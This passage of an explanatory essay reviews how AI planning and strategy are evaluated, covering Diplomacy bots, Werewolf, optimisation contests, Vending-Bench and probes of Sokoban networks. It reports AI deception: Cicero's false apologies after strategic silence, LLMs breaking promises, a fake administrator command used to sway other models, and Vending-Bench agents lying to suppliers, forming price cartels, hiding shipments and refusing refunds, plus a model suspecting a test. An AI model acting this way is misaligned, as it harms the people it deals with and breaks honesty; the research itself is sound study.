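Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it joins a planning engine to a language model. The planning engine predicts the other players' orders from the board, their conversations with Cicero and the way people usually play, then looks for the best orders in response. It gives the language model an "intent", which lists the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it is trying to get the recipient to give. The language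 model turns this into a message, such as a request for support. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would probably weaken Cicero's position.

The conversation also affects the plan. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. If England accepted, the planning engine estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw and pulled back Cicero's forces. If England refused, the engine estimated about a 90% chance that England would attack, kept Cicero's armies on the coast and attacked Edinburgh.

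In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored 25.8% on average and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Cicero used both its planning engine and its language model in every game, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

### Playing without messages

Diplomacy players already have a version without messages, called gunboat or no-press. Meta built a program for it called Diplodocus, using planning methods closely related to Cicero's. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of 62 people and four programs, two of which were versions of Diplodocus. Each program played 50 games, always against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

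| Program | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Playing itself while staying close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with more freedom to depart from human play | 26% |
| BRBot | Finding the best replies to an imitation of human players | 23% |
| DORA | Playing itself, without human games | 13% |

The scores have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

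Diplodocus scored about as well in games without messages as Cicero did in games with them. This suggests that planning of this kind can account for a score like Cicero's, but Cicero's messages may still have mattered. Its opponents were negotiating too, and a silent player among people making deals might do much worse.

DORA's result shows that the silent game still requires cooperation. DORA is superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, yet it scored slightly below average against six people. It had trained only by playing against copies of itself, and one expert who reviewed its games thought it misjudged what people were likely to do.

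Players can deceive one another without words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a recollection by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, of a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. Forbidding messages therefore removes language from the test but leaves signalling, trust and betrayal. The silent game is a good test of strategic reasoning without fluency, but it doesn't separate planning from social judgement.

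Zijlstra also changed his play after facing Diplodocus. Playing as England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, recaptured ground there later and finished in a very strong position. When under attack, he now heads for areas that are easier to hold, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, before defending his home centres. He still won't copy its opening as Germany, which relies on fleets and leaves the border with France weak. He suspects copying it would improve his average result, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a good game.

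Experts were less reliable judges. Three of them reviewed anonymised games by the four programs and rated Diplodocus-Low's overall strength "exceptional", "very strong" and "very weak". Each saw only seven of its games, and no two saw the same ones, so its average over 50 games is a much better guide to its strength.

### Changing the messages or the reasoning

Testers can also keep the planning engine the same and change what the players say. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the last 60.

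Restricting messages to game actions gave the best result, but it yielded only 0.2 more supply centres than sending random messages (95% interval: −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

Sensible messages therefore make little difference when copies of Cicero play each other. This is weaker evidence about games with people, because copies of one program may predict each other's moves well without talking. A more direct test would have Cicero play against people who can negotiate, with its messages blocked in half the games.

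The opposite experiment changes how much a model reasons and leaves it free to talk. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had models negotiate with copies of themselves in three games, with reasoning on or off. In one game, two players with different private values discuss how to divide a set of items and then submit secret proposals. Both get nothing if the proposals conflict. Across the three games in English, GPT-5 averaged 62.5 out of 100 without reasoning and 95.2 with it.

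Reasoning clearly improves the score, but the improvement doesn't measure strategy alone. A model that reasons before it writes may also write better messages, and the score falls when a game ends early because a player broke the format rules.

### Comparing what players say with what they do

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games between people and Cicero, which took more than 200 player-hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Before each negotiation, the people entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which of the messages they received seemed to be lies.

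To compare messages with orders, the researchers needed a program that could extract the moves a message describes. Annotators labelled 8,878 passages from earlier human games in abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. About half contained no information about moves. The researchers then trained the program on these labels and used it to find two kinds of event.

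Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests moving it to Sweden instead. If Germany's final orders send the fleet to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany. If Germany agrees but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Sender | Recipient is a person | Recipient is Cicero |
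|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games, though copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every player were equally good. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was probably the stronger player. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

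Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy, and that people are more persuasive and more deceptive than it is. The evidence that it wins through strategy is good, since it won despite persuading people only half as often as other people did. But players may have rejected its suggestions because they came from a program, not because the arguments were poor. The players knew that they were facing a program and became fairly good at identifying it. They certainly treated Cicero differently, since 5.3% of their messages to it were deliberate lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another.

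The evidence on deception is weaker. Cicero broke commitments in 0.8% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another. But in an accuracy check, about half of the broken commitments the detection program flagged were false alarms, so its errors could explain a difference this small. The rate also measures how often players break their word, not how well they deceive, and Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest.

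Cicero could mislead people without breaking a commitment. Zijlstra explains that when an honest message would have hurt Cicero's position, its filters rejected every candidate message, so it sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and people often believed it. A program that looks for orders that contradict promises would miss both the silence and the excuse.

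Asking players whom they distrust is an unreliable way to measure deception. Human players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. In messages between people, recipients caught only 5 of the 45 that senders had marked as lies.

### General language models at Diplomacy

Cicero's language model was small by current standards, at 2.7 billion parameters, and was trained specially on Diplomacy games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets general language models play the full game without special training. The harness describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score rewards a model for surviving, holding supply centres and winning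 early.

Larger models generally did better, but this score again combines talk and moves. The researchers therefore also had the top two models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2, play without messages. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points with them (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies.

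These results barely support that idea. The change in o3's lead is 2.45 points, but the two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points on that change, so it could easily be luck.

Full games use many tokens and rarely reach the same position twice. The researchers therefore also replayed single moments many times, which takes about an eightieth as many tokens. They call this method critical state analysis. In one experiment, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiations to change their minds. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to use reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command to obey. They ran each approach 20 times with each of three models as Turkey, and Mistral-Small played everyone else.

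The fake command succeeded 31% of the time, and lies succeeded 11% of the time. Apologies also did clearly better than reason, empathy and fairness, which had little effect.

Replaying one moment isolates persuasion well, because the board and the listeners stay the same while the speaker's approach changes. But an attempt counted as a success if the listener stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, and a listener can rate Turkey as neutral and still attack it. Testers could play out the turn and count the attacks to see whether the words changed any moves. They should also try other listeners, since a stronger model might ignore the fake command.

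Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify promises that four models made and to judge whether the models' next orders kept those promises. The models broke 35% to 51% of their promises. They broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that the models are beginning to understand what each promise requires them to give up.

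Simple mistakes could produce the same pattern. A support order has to match what another unit is doing, whereas a player can often stay neutral by doing nothing. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the main benchmark as invalid. Separately counting promises that failed because of an invalid order would help distinguish betrayal from error.

### Scoring each role in Werewolf

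Werewolf, Game Arena's third game alongside chess and poker, depends even more on talk. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The village side has four ordinary villagers, a seer who each night learns one player's role, and a doctor who each night protects one player. By day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when they make up half the surviving players.

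Win rates can mislead when the sides have unequal chances. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under standard rules, and the village won 73.4%. Under those rules, the seer could announce its role immediately and the doctor could then protect it every night. The village's win rate fell to 56.7% after the researchers banned protecting the same player twice in a row and made several other changes.

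Eight models then played 31,472 games under the new rules. With so many games, the luck of role assignment largely evens out, but a plain win rate still weights each role by its number of seats. The seer has one seat in eight, so a model that won 20 percentage points less often than others as the seer would have an overall win rate only 2.5 points lower.

The researchers therefore calculated each model's win rate in each role and set the weights of the roles by solving an artificial game with three players. One player picks a role to make the difference between two models as large as possible, and the other two each pick a model to do better in that role. At equilibrium, the roles that best distinguish the models tend to get the most weight. A model's rating is its average lead in win rate over its opponents, weighted by how often each opponent and role is picked at equilibrium.

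Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of +0.1 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini came last with −6.8. Elo ratings and two voting methods put the models in the same order, so scoring by role is mainly useful for locating weaknesses. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had particular trouble as the seer.

Role scores don't separate talk from strategy, however. A seer can fail by investigating the wrong players, revealing its role too early or not convincing anyone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the weak seers struggled to share what they knew without attracting suspicion, but a win rate can't confirm this. A tester could replace every seer's speeches with a plain statement of what it has learned, but still let it choose its investigations and votes. If the weak seers then won about as often as the strong ones, their talk was probably the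 problem.

Votes are a poor substitute for this experiment. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on a measure of successful voting, because the players tended to agree on a target during the debate and vote together. A model's vote is therefore weak evidence of what it had worked out for itself.

### When talking is part of the strategy

Wongkamjan and colleagues object that "Diplomacy without Communication is not Diplomacy". Deciding whom to approach, what to reveal and when to break a promise takes strategic reasoning, so a test without messages leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. This is a good reason not to treat results from the game without messages as a measure of skill at the full game.

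Testers can separate choosing what to say from wording it well. In Cicero, the planning engine chooses the intent and the language model writes the message. Testers could measure how much the wording matters by keeping the intents and substituting a better or worse language model, and how much the choice of what to say matters by keeping the language model and supplying worse intents.

Even then, the credit may not divide neatly. Suppose that a system wins these shares of its games:

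| | Weak wording | Good wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strategy | 10% | 15% |
| Good strategy | 30% | 60% |

Better strategy adds 20 percentage points when the wording is weak and 45 when it is good. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory, averages these two gains, crediting strategy with 32.5 points of the 50-point improvement and wording with the other 17.5. Testers should report all four results, because the average doesn't show how much the effect of each depends on the other.

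## Scoring optimisation when the best answer is unknown

In hard routing and scheduling problems, almost any answer works to some degree, and nobody knows the best one. They differ from games, which have a winner, and from plans, which either reach their goal or fail. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes a programming contest problem in which a program has to pick 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and find a short route for them. There are about 10²⁰⁰ possible answers, so a tester can't find the shortest route and give it full marks.

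Testers can sometimes calculate a limit that no answer can beat. In the earlier delivery problem, with a depot and four stops, every round trip uses two roads at each of the five places. The two shortest roads at each place add up to 7, 8, 8, 8 and 7 kilometres, or 38 in total. Adding up place by place counts each road in a route twice, so no route can be shorter than half of 38, or 19 kilometres. Even without knowing the best route, a tester can tell that a 20-kilometre route is at most about 5% too long. On harder problems such limits are often too loose to help, and testers compare answers with one another instead.

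### Four scores for the same answers

Suppose that two systems and 100 people solve two routing problems:

| | System A | System B | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance route | 2,100 km, beats 80 people | 2,200 km, beats 20 people | 2,000 km |
| City route | 125 km, beats 70 people | 105 km, beats 95 people | 100 km |

The simplest score is the raw value, which here is the total distance. The second is the average ratio of the best known distance to the system's distance. The third is the system's average rank among the contestants.

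The fourth is a rating derived from rank. If every contestant had an Elo rating of 1200, the Elo formula run backwards would turn each result into a "performance":

performance = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(people beaten / people not beaten)

System A's performances are 1441 and 1347, and System B's are 959 and 1712. In this example, the rating combines each system's two performances, counting the better one twice as much as the worse one.

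| Score | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | 2,225 km | 2,305 km | A |
| Average ratio to best known | 87.6% | 93.1% | B |
| Average place | 26th | 43.5th | A |
| Rating | 1410 | 1461 | B |

The winner changes with each scoring method. A wins on total distance because its 100-kilometre advantage on the long route outweighs any difference in the city. B wins on the ratio, which gives both problems equal weight, because A's city route is 25% longer than the best. A wins again on places because the long-distance results are tightly bunched, with 60 people between the two systems. B wins on the rating because of its one excellent result, though A would lead by 1394 to 1335 on a plain average of the performances.

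A company paying for fuel should use the total distance. The ratio is better for judging ability across problems, but it changes whenever someone finds a better answer. If someone found an 80-kilometre city route, B's ratio there would drop from 95% to 76% even though its route hadn't changed. Places and ratings don't need a best known answer, but they depend on who takes part.

### ALE-Bench

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems by comparing them with thousands of human contestants. It uses 40 past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The problems include routing, production planning and controlling several agents at once. Short contests last about four hours and long ones one or two weeks.

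The system must write a program that solves many different cases, typically with 2 to 10 seconds for each. It can run drafts on sample cases, see the scores, look at pictures of the solutions and revise. Its final submission then runs on hidden cases, on servers that match AtCoder's hardware, and is given the place it would have taken in the original contest. An Elo-like method converts that place to a performance score, usually between 0 and 3500. The test therefore measures skill at designing and coding an optimisation method, and doesn't measure how well a system would plan a route directly.

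The first results, from 2025, show how much feedback helps. People averaged 1260.

| Model | Average performance, one attempt | Average performance, four hours of revision | Rating after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 | 1636 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 | 1960 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1520 | 2104 |

o4-mini-high's rating of 2104 would put it in the top 11.8% of people, but its average performance would put it only in the top 22.3%. AtCoder designed its ratings to encourage risk-taking, so high results raise them and low ones do little to lower them. People with similar ratings reach a performance of 1600 on 56.2% of problems, whereas the model did so on 32.5%. After one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9 points behind o4-mini-high on average performance but 179 points ahead on rating. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the average for AI systems, along with the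 spread of results.

They also built ALE-Agent, a harness that gives the model advice on standard techniques and has it develop many programs in parallel. On a subset of ten problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1198 with ordinary revision and 1879 with ALE-Agent, while the cost per problem rose from $11 to $100. Most of the gain came from the parallel search, which produced about 1,000 programs, far more than a person could write. The agent did much better in short contests (2285) than in long ones (1474), where people have time to develop more sophisticated methods.

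The problems and many human solutions were public, so the models might have seen them in training. Imajuku and colleagues found no noticeable change in performance around the models' training cut-off dates. A contest organiser also read the 12 best programs from the revision experiment and found no sign of copying. These findings make wholesale copying unlikely, although a model could still have learned useful ideas from old solutions.

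The current version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) dates from 21 March 2026, so it predates the models released that autumn. One of its settings takes 15 samples and keeps the program with the median score on 50 local cases. This reduces the effect of a lucky attempt, but the results aren't directly comparable with those from four hours of revision. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming Agent Evaluation on ALE Bench* lists a January 2026 score of 1,909 for Leeroo, an agent that also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 30 points higher than ALE-Agent's score, but the gap is too small to rank the two because ALE-Agent's score comes from ten problems.

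### Live contests against people

Live contests provide stronger evidence because the problems are new to everyone.

| Contest | AI system | Place |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 46, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 154th |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st |
| World Tour Finals 2025 | OpenAI model | 2nd |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st |
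| World Tour Finals 2026 | OpenAI system | 1st |

The World Tour Finals bring together about a dozen of the world's best contestants. In the 2025 heuristic final, which lasted ten hours, Przemysław Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's model scored 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. Dębiak's score was 9.5% higher, but the scores alone don't show whether that gap reflects a minor adjustment or a much better method.

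The December contest had 804 human participants and lasted four hours. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which cost about $1,300 in total. Its winning program used a method the problem's author had not expected. Sakana AI also reports that the agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, which would place it only 66th among active users. The rating is a better guide than a single first place to how the agent would do next time.

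By 2026 the best human programmers had lost their lead. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic final, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score. His estimate is rough, but extra working time is easier to interpret than a difference in points. OpenAI's system then won the separate algorithm final, where answers are either right or wrong. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human contestants solved.

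The rules of the 2026 heuristic final reduced the chance that a program would win by fitting the visible tests. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* explains that contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and that the final ranking used only each contestant's last valid submission, run on new inputs. Contestants had equal time but unequal resources. In four hours a person might revise a program a dozen times, while ALE-Agent can try a thousand versions. A tester interested in efficiency should therefore also report the cost and the number of attempts.

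### Optimisation power in bits

Ranks and ratings require other contestants. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a score that needs none. It asks how rarely a random outcome would be at least as good as the one the system achieved:

bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

An outcome that only one random outcome in 1,024 would match is worth 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit means that half as many random outcomes would do as well. The delivery problem has 12 possible loops, so it can serve as an example:

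| Route length | Loops at least as short | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km (the best) | 1 of 12 | 3.6 |
| 21 km (nearest stop first) | 2 of 12 | 2.6 |
| 25 km | 5 of 12 | 1.3 |
| 33 km (the worst) | 12 of 12 | 0 |

The scale applies to any problem whose outcomes can be ranked, and to any system, whether or not it can use language. In principle, the scale could compare a route finder with a chess engine.

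The main objection is that the score depends on which outcomes the tester counts. Suppose the tester also counts lists that repeat some stops and miss others, ranking them below all complete routes. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 lists of four stops. Two of them give the 20-kilometre loop, one in each direction, so that route now scores log₂(256/2) = 7 bits. The 21-kilometre route rises from 2.6 to 6 bits. Adding failures raises every score by the same amount, so the difference between two systems on one problem stays the same, but the total has no fixed meaning.

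Weighting the outcomes differently can also change the differences between scores. If the tester used ordinary drivers as the baseline and a quarter of them found the best route, that route would be worth only 2 bits. If half took the 21-kilometre route, that route would be worth 0.4 bits, and the gap between the two would grow from 1 bit to 1.6. Yudkowsky's definition requires the tester to supply the weights. He observes that people tend to start from their own abilities, so they give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them.

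More bits don't necessarily mean a harder problem. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader, Toby, compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. The first is to make all the digits the same. Only two outputs do this (all ones or all zeros), so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a pleasant song as an audio file. Many more outputs succeed, so a song is worth fewer bits, yet composing a good song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be harder for someone trying random outputs. He defends the definition, but also concedes that bits don't measure what people find difficult.

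Other readers object that the formula omits the number of attempts. A program that tries 1,024 random routes on a large problem and keeps the shortest will typically score between 10 and 11 bits without any skill. A reply in *How to measure optimisation power* is that the score already accounts for resource use, since a system that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing. This reply holds only if every system is given the same time and memory.

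For the problem with 10²⁰⁰ answers, a uniquely best answer would score about 664 bits. But a tester can't find the best answer or count how many answers are better than a given one. Random sampling can estimate low scores, but confirming even 30 bits would take billions of samples. Yudkowsky accepts that testers can't get exact scores for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

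### A year of business scored in money

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine and is scored in money. Petersson (2025) designed the first version to test whether models could stay coherent over a long series of simple decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up.

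Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the company's own test. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to maximise its bank balance. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the vending machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so a large final balance is good evidence that the agent kept the business working.

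The strongest models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year. This is the best evidence that the test captures sustained planning, and testers can check it by plotting activity as well as money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these balances from September, along with examples of the models' conduct:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
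| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels when competing |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Luck can change the models' ranking because each average comes from only five or six runs. On the main leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but their error ranges are $2,094 and $1,181. Halving such a range takes about four times as many runs, which would cost roughly $16,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A cheaper improvement might be to give every model the same weather, customers and supplier failures, much as Game Arena deals the same poker hands twice.

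The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. A year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these amounts reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

Bargaining by message is a more serious confound, because it brings conversational skill back into the score. Suppose two agents each sell 10,000 sodas at $2, with the same stock and schedule. If the first pays its supplier $1.35 per soda and the second negotiates the price down to $1, the first makes a gross profit of $6,500 and the second makes $10,000, or 54% more from the same plan. Testers could measure this effect by repeating the test with fixed supplier prices.

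Some of that bargaining is dishonest. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This rule is meant to exclude memory errors, though it may miss some lies.

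The results don't show how much these tactics affect earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, and Claude Opus 5.5 lied but earned less than its predecessor. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned much less than previous Opus and Sonnet models. These models differ in many other ways, so a fairer comparison would run one model with and without a rule against false claims.

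An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may also affect its score. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. The model recalled details of the benchmark's paper, including how the simulation models demand, and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, but the report doesn't establish this. Testers could check by changing the setting and the demand rules enough that the paper no longer helps.

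Andon Labs has since tested models on running real businesses, in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of $203. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten both, so over this short period the ranking mostly rewarded spending little.

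## Looking for planning inside systems that do not speak

A system may score just as well by habit as by looking ahead. In the earlier delivery problem, the driver who always goes to the nearest stop does almost as well as possible without comparing routes. The difference matters when conditions change. If a road closes, a driver who compares routes can find the new best one, while the nearest-stop driver may go a long way round.

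Testers can't ask a chess engine or a puzzle-solving network which of these it does, but they can vary how long it computes before it moves, or examine and alter its internal activity.

### More time before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained neural networks to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that also appears in PDDL tests. Sokoban suits this question because one careless push can make a level unsolvable, for example by trapping a box in a corner. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in planning procedure or a simulator of the game to consult. The most successful design, called DRC, runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal activity over from one move to the next. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

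After training, the researchers made the networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board stayed the same, so the networks gained computing time but no information. On 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, waiting raised the DRC networks' success rate by about 5%. A simpler network with memory, called an LSTM, did not improve. A network following a fixed habit would make the same move however long it waited, so the gain suggests that the DRC networks were still computing something useful during the wait.

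In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. Beyond 16 steps, success fell slightly, so testers should try several waiting times. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box on those levels onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes.

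The network had also learned to gain time on its own, often by walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step cost it some reward. Giving the network six waiting steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same amount of waiting, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circling therefore seems to have given the network time to compute. A test that scores action efficiency, as ARC-AGI-3 does, would penalize it.

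A gain from waiting does not prove that a network plans. Each round of computation in a DRC network mostly connects neighbouring squares, so extra rounds might help only by letting information cross the board. A network's design can also prevent it from gaining by waiting, whether or not it relies on habit. A ResNet retains nothing between moves, so it produces the same output whenever it receives the same board. The ResNet that Guez and colleagues trained still solved 96% of the ordinary levels.

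### Reading a plan with a probe

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plans, by their definition, if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Checking this requires looking inside the network.

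They used probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, each layer of their DRC network holds 32 numbers. One probe used these numbers to predict which way a box would next leave that square: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next arrive. The probe gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest:

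score of an answer = sum of (weight for that answer × activity)

Suppose a square has only two numbers, 1 and 2. If the weights for "right" are 2 and 1, its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the weights for "never" are −1 and 2, its score is −1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 3. The probe outputs "right" because it has the higher score.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, using what the agent later did as the correct answers. As a control, they also trained similar probes on the board itself, because a probe might predict the agent's route from the positions of the walls and boxes, which would reveal nothing about the network. The probes that used the network's activity were far more accurate.

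The combined predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the network sometimes replaced a short but impossible route with a longer one. During five waiting steps, the predictions came closer to what the agent went on to do, which supports the explanation that extra time helps because the agent uses it to plan. The agent also began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as the probes began to read its routes accurately.

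### Changing the plan

Information that predicts behaviour may not help cause it. A car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop, but pushing the needle to "full" won't keep the car running. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change a network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes as expected.

Bush and colleagues took a probe's weights for the answer they wanted and added them to the activity at a square. In the example above, adding the weights for "never" changes the activity from 1 and 2 to 0 and 4. The score for "right" stays at 4, but the score for "never" rises to 8, so the probe's answer changes to "never".

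They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of 200 levels they tried to redirect the agent, and in another 200 they tried to redirect a box. As a control, they repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size. The network took the long route in these shares of cases:

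| Layer changed | Agent, probe's weights | Agent, random weights | Box, probe's weights | Box, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights had the intended effect surprisingly often, so without them as a control, the 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 would look like stronger evidence than it is. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random weights almost never had the intended effect there.

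These levels were simple and hand-made. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried interventions on difficult standard levels, which were less successful for most probes. The predictive score in this table falls when a probe misses an event or predicts one that doesn't happen. The last column counts the most favourable of several attempted changes in each position.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score, out of 100 | Successful interventions |
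|---|---|---|
| Directions of the boxes | 86.4 | 82.5% |
| Directions of the agent | 72.3 | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 13.2% |

The probe accurately predicts which box the network will move next, but changing the activity the probe uses seldom changes which box the network moves. A tester who relied only on predictive scores would have overestimated how much that information affects the network's moves. Still, a failed intervention doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the probe may have identified the wrong activity to change.

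### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

A later study located the plan without probes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected a DRC network's 96 grids of activity, each of which has one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of the grids hold parts of the plan. In one of them, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network builds its plan like this:

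1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends the marks square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger marks suppresses the other.

The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target first. It does not appear to count the steps.

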